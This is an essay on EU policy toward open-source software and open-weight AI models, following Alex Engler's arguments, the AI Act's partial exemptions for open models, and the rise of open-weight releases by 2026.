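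European officials are trying something like this. In its June 2026 strategy, the Commission admitted that the EU had allocated €800 million to open source in its current budget period without paying enough attention to long-term upkeep. It plans to list the most exposed dependencies and create an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support essential components. The Sovereign Tech Agency is also piloting a European version of its fund. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asked developers to name up to three projects they considered important and describe the problems those projects face. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for much more than a pilot, with at least €350 million over seven years.

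### Developers in policymaking

Asking developers which projects matter is a modest version of Engler's last recommendation. He found developers' absence from policy discussions "quite notable" because they know so much and their default settings often become standard.

The scikit-learn grant is good evidence for Engler's view. French officials first asked the maintainers to expand into deep learning and provide a "sovereign" alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers replied that deep learning wasn't the project's speciality and that enough of the money had to go to maintenance, and the officials relented. One conversation with people who knew the software may have saved France from spending millions on a rival to two frameworks with far larger staffs.

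Engler didn't say which developers to invite. His own argument about control makes the choice hard, because a committee that recruits by expertise could fill up with Google and Facebook staff. Independent maintainers are harder to recruit. Many already work on their projects unpaid in the evenings, so an invitation to a week of meetings in Brussels is little use to them without a salary or a grant.

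The European Commission has begun to deal with the cost by giving individual grants to help open-source contributors take part in standards work for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. It also plans "policy labs" where developers would meet policymakers, and says that standards for the AI Act will need technical input from open-source communities. The Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) propose tracking progress by counting the open-source organisations and experts who take part in standards work, but engineers from a large company such as Google could meet that target on their own.

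## From open code to open models: the EU AI Act

By 2022 the debate in Brussels had moved from software libraries to trained models. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 attached its main duties to high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform many tasks and go into many products, so it has no single intended use. Its developer would therefore have had almost no duties under the draft. In May 2022 France proposed giving these developers more duties. At the time, France held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws.

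*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) describes what the French text would have required of developers whose GPAI models could become part of a high-risk product. They would have had to manage the model's risks, oversee the training data, write technical documentation, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and register the model in an EU database. Almost any language model could help sort job applications, so in practice these duties would have covered nearly all GPAI models, including those published for free.

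A developer could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. A developer who found a pattern of misuse had to act on it. A company that offers API access can cut off a customer, but a developer who has published the model object, meaning the trained model as a file, cannot.

In August 2022, Engler objected to the proposal in a Brookings post, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. He expected it to expose open developers to legal trouble, because regulators in different member states might interpret the rules differently, and a company whose product had caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the underlying model's developers. He thought many developers would then decide not to release their models, which would give large companies more influence and leave outside researchers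 with fewer models to examine for bias, unreliable code or carbon emissions. Engler wanted the law to regulate risky uses of models and leave their publication unregulated.

Engler cited his 2021 report and wrote that its findings on adoption, fairness and science were "largely true for GPAI as well". The finding on adoption carries over easily, since a free model saves even more work than a free library. The case for public scrutiny is weaker for models. A programmer can read the default penalty on large weights in scikit-learn's code, but nobody can find a prejudice against older applicants by reading billions of weights, so people have to test for it.

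The August post also omitted an exemption that weakens its case. The French text exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees and less than €50 million in turnover from GPAI duties, as Engler and Renda pointed out a month later, so the proposal was milder towards small developers than a reader of the post would think. Some fear of liability was still reasonable, because it was unclear whether a loose group of volunteers would count as a small company.

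### A hiring product, rented or held

The paper with Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Brussels think tank CEPS, came out in September 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund it. Engler and Renda recommended exempting anyone who puts a whole model online under an open-source licence. A company that then used the model for a high-risk purpose would bear all the duties itself.

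They borrowed a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily spot a risk and reduce it. They thought that for an open model, this was the company using it, which knows what the model will be used for and can inspect it. They were less sure about models that need a great deal of hardware to run.

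For models behind an API, Engler and Renda would have let high-risk use continue but warned companies that they might be unable to comply. By November Engler wanted a stricter rule. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), he wrote that developers selling models for high-risk uses "should have to transfer the AI model object", along with documentation of the data and training. The buyer would then take full legal responsibility. Engler wanted the rule to apply to every pre-trained model, so that lawmakers would not need to define GPAI.

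Suppose a small company sells software that scores job applicants out of 100 by sending each CV through an API to another company's language model. To check for sex bias, the small company makes two copies of each of 10,000 CVs, identical except for a male or female first name. If each request uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the price is $5 per million tokens, the 20,000 requests cost $100. The copies with female names score three points lower on average.

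The company now knows it has a problem, but it has few ways to fix it. It can remove the names, but the model may still respond to mentions of a women's college or a netball club. Some developers let clients fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples, but the client still can't look inside the model to find out what lowered the scores. If the developer replaces the model, the company has to start again.

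If the company holds the model object, it can run the same test on its own machines and trace which parts of the network respond to the names. It can remove those parts, retrain the model on corrected examples and repeat the test after each change. The model stays the same until the company alters it, so a regulator can examine the exact model used on the applicants.

The example supports Engler's argument about repairs better than his argument about price. He thought API charges would discourage thorough testing, but $100 is less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time. Holding the model also brings costs, because the company needs suitable hardware and somebody who knows how to use it. Developers would object, as Engler expected, because they prefer to charge for access and guard their intellectual property. A developer who gave the file to several hundred hiring companies would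 have to assume that one of them would leak it, so for popular models his rule would come close to requiring open release.

### Does openness spread power or concentrate it?

In both 2021 and 2022, Engler valued openness for transparency and research and worried about the power of large technology companies. But he changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how openness affects that power. He warned in 2021 that free frameworks might entrench Google and Facebook, then argued in 2022 that open models would shift influence to a wider range of people.

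Much of the difference comes from his examples. Google and Facebook ran the frameworks he cited. For models, he pointed to EleutherAI, a group of researchers that had been building open language models since 2020, and to Bloom, which more than 900 researchers trained on a French government supercomputer to handle 46 human languages. A company, Hugging Face, still organised the work on Bloom.

Engler didn't discuss another difference between frameworks and models. A framework needs constant work, so its users depend on whoever approves the changes. A released model is a finished file, and its developer can't alter copies people have already downloaded. Users become dependent again when the model goes out of date and they need someone to publish a better one.

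The September paper makes the two positions harder to reconcile. In it, Engler and Renda wrote that companies gain clout, trained recruits and access to research by releasing models. In 2021, Engler thought these same benefits were entrenching Google and Facebook. If so, a large company that releases a popular model could also entrench itself.

Both claims can be true if the effect depends on who releases the model. Outsiders spread power when they release a model, but a dominant company may add to its own. Engler didn't draw this distinction, and the exemption he proposed would have covered both Facebook and EleutherAI.

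### Who can document or repair a model

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticized Engler's position on Twitter, and VentureBeat reported the exchange. She argued that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. If the law places no requirements on them, a company that later uses the model may have no way to find out what the data contained. In the hiring example, the company could have all the model's weights and still not know whether the model was trained on a decade of biased recruitment decisions.

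Engler replied that he wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing but still regulate the models when people used them. He said rules on release would not stop companies from selling access through APIs, so they would lead to more companies like OpenAI and fewer open alternatives. He also noted that developers could release their models outside the EU.

This is a reasonable defence of open release, but it doesn't address Bender's point about documentation. Engler's November proposal partly does, since it would require developers to provide documentation with the model. But it applied to commercial sales, and a volunteer who publishes a model has no customer to give documentation to. Bender suggested banning commercial products built on poorly documented models. That would fit Engler's approach quite well, because the duty would fall on the company selling the product. She doubted a ban would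 be enough, since private individuals could still download a model and flood websites with abuse.

In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, published in April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made a broader case against exempting GPAI. According to the AI Now Institute, whose staff helped lead the work, more than 50 people and institutions signed the brief. A policy director at Hugging Face was among the signatories. Engler had cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence that company scientists are not free to work as they choose.

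Gebru and colleagues argued that some harms originate in the model and persist in any product that a company builds on it. For example, models can memorise people's phone numbers and medical documents, or reproduce hate speech from their training data. Companies that build on a model usually lack the access, money and skill to fix these faults. If the law regulated only the final product, the original developer could profit from the model and leave the smaller company with the responsibility.

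Engler's transfer rule would solve the problem of access but not those of money and skill, and it could waste a lot of effort. If 500 companies build on a model that leaks phone numbers, each has to find and fix a fault that the developer could have fixed once. By Calabresi's principle, the developer should be responsible for that fault, and the hiring company for how applicants are scored. Engler was right that no developer can anticipate every use, but developers should still check for faults that affect all uses.

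The AI Now Institute's brief on general-purpose AI (GPAI) was mainly about large companies. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief had no separate section on open-source AI. The brief therefore left open how much testing a group of volunteers should have to do before publishing a model.

### Misuse after release

Engler called harmful uses of widely available models outside commercial products "proliferation harms". His examples included deepfake pornography, harassment and disinformation. He conceded that his transfer rule would probably make these harms "mildly worse", but claimed that no model-level measure could prevent them, because people can retrain even a well-designed model on abusive material. He preferred to rely on content moderation by online platforms and laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

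The obvious objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Engler accepted this, but he thought it unfair to make open developers liable for misuse they can't monitor or stop after release. A critic can reply that the law should therefore require tests before release, because that is the only time when anyone can act on the model itself.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the kind of measure Engler thought futile. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the model's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

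Engler was right that such a measure doesn't prevent misuse. A model that passes four-fifths of a hacking test is still useful to a criminal, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. But the measure doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a real but modest obstacle. Prevention is too high a standard, since lawmakers accept many safety measures that only reduce harm. A better standard is whether the reduction justifies what legitimate users lose, such as security staff testing their own systems.

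Hacking also shows the limits of the alternative Engler recommended. Moderators can take down a deepfake or a racist post, but an attack on a hospital's computers needn't pass through a social network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Engler mentioned cyberattacks in 2021 but did not include them among his examples of proliferation harms in 2022.

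### What the final Act exempts

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, and the Act reached the Official Journal in July 2024 after negotiations with the Parliament, according to European Sources Online. Lawmakers gave open models a partial exemption after rejecting a full one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a free model can count as placed on the market if its developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The duties on general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

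The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets four main duties:

| Duty of the model's developer | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
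| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives the lawmakers' view that transparency and an open-source licence are not enough to exempt such models from the Act's obligations.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a downloadable model with a restrictive licence may not qualify. DATUREX's *Recital 103* also separates free components from those a company charges for or otherwise monetises, for instance by selling technical support.

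The Act has a separate rule for complete AI systems. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act doesn't apply to systems under open-source licences unless somebody markets or uses them as high-risk systems, or they fall under its bans or transparency rules. This is close to what Engler wanted. For models, the Act requires a summary of training content, which is part of what Bender wanted, though much less than thorough documentation.

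Engler wanted companies in high-risk fields to get both a model's file and information about the model, but the Act doesn't include his transfer rule. A hiring company that uses a closed model through an API is entitled to information about it but not to the file. If the company downloads an ordinary open model, it gets the file, but the developer doesn't have to supply the same information.

His approach also depends on duties that are not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For now, the developer of a model has duties under the Act, while a company that scores job applicants with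 it doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, which is roughly the opposite of what Engler wanted.

From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The lawmakers list cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse as possible precautions. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the precautions need only withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't involve significant technical modification. The lawmakers therefore require providers of open models to make misuse harder, while accepting that a determined person can still retrain the model.

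### Who releases open models now

Engler predicted in August 2022 that companies would have less reason to release models as the models became more commercial. He was largely right about the top companies. OpenAI had published GPT-2, but by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their strongest models closed.

He was wrong about companies in general. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a "Cambrian Explosion" of open-weight models in 2025, with far more developers than the closed market has. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, lists early 2026 releases from the companies Arcee AI, MiniMax, Ant Group and Cohere. Constantin reports that Moonshot, another company, says its Kimi K3.1 Pro rivals the top American models at coding. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what models can do, the best open-weight models have trailed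 the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Engler's forecast fits a market leader, which gives up sales by publishing its best model. A challenger with few customers has fewer sales to lose, and a free model can bring it users and a reputation. Engler had described much the same benefits for TensorFlow and PyTorch.

Open models have therefore spread power, but mostly to other companies, not the non-profit projects Engler hoped for. Size is probably part of the reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than a single graphics chip can hold. A small hiring company could download the file but would probably have to pay somebody else to run it. Engler and Renda doubted that the user should bear all the responsibility in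 this case.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. Companies will keep publishing expensive models only while it pays them to, and the EU's exemption for open models doesn't require Moonshot to publish its next one.
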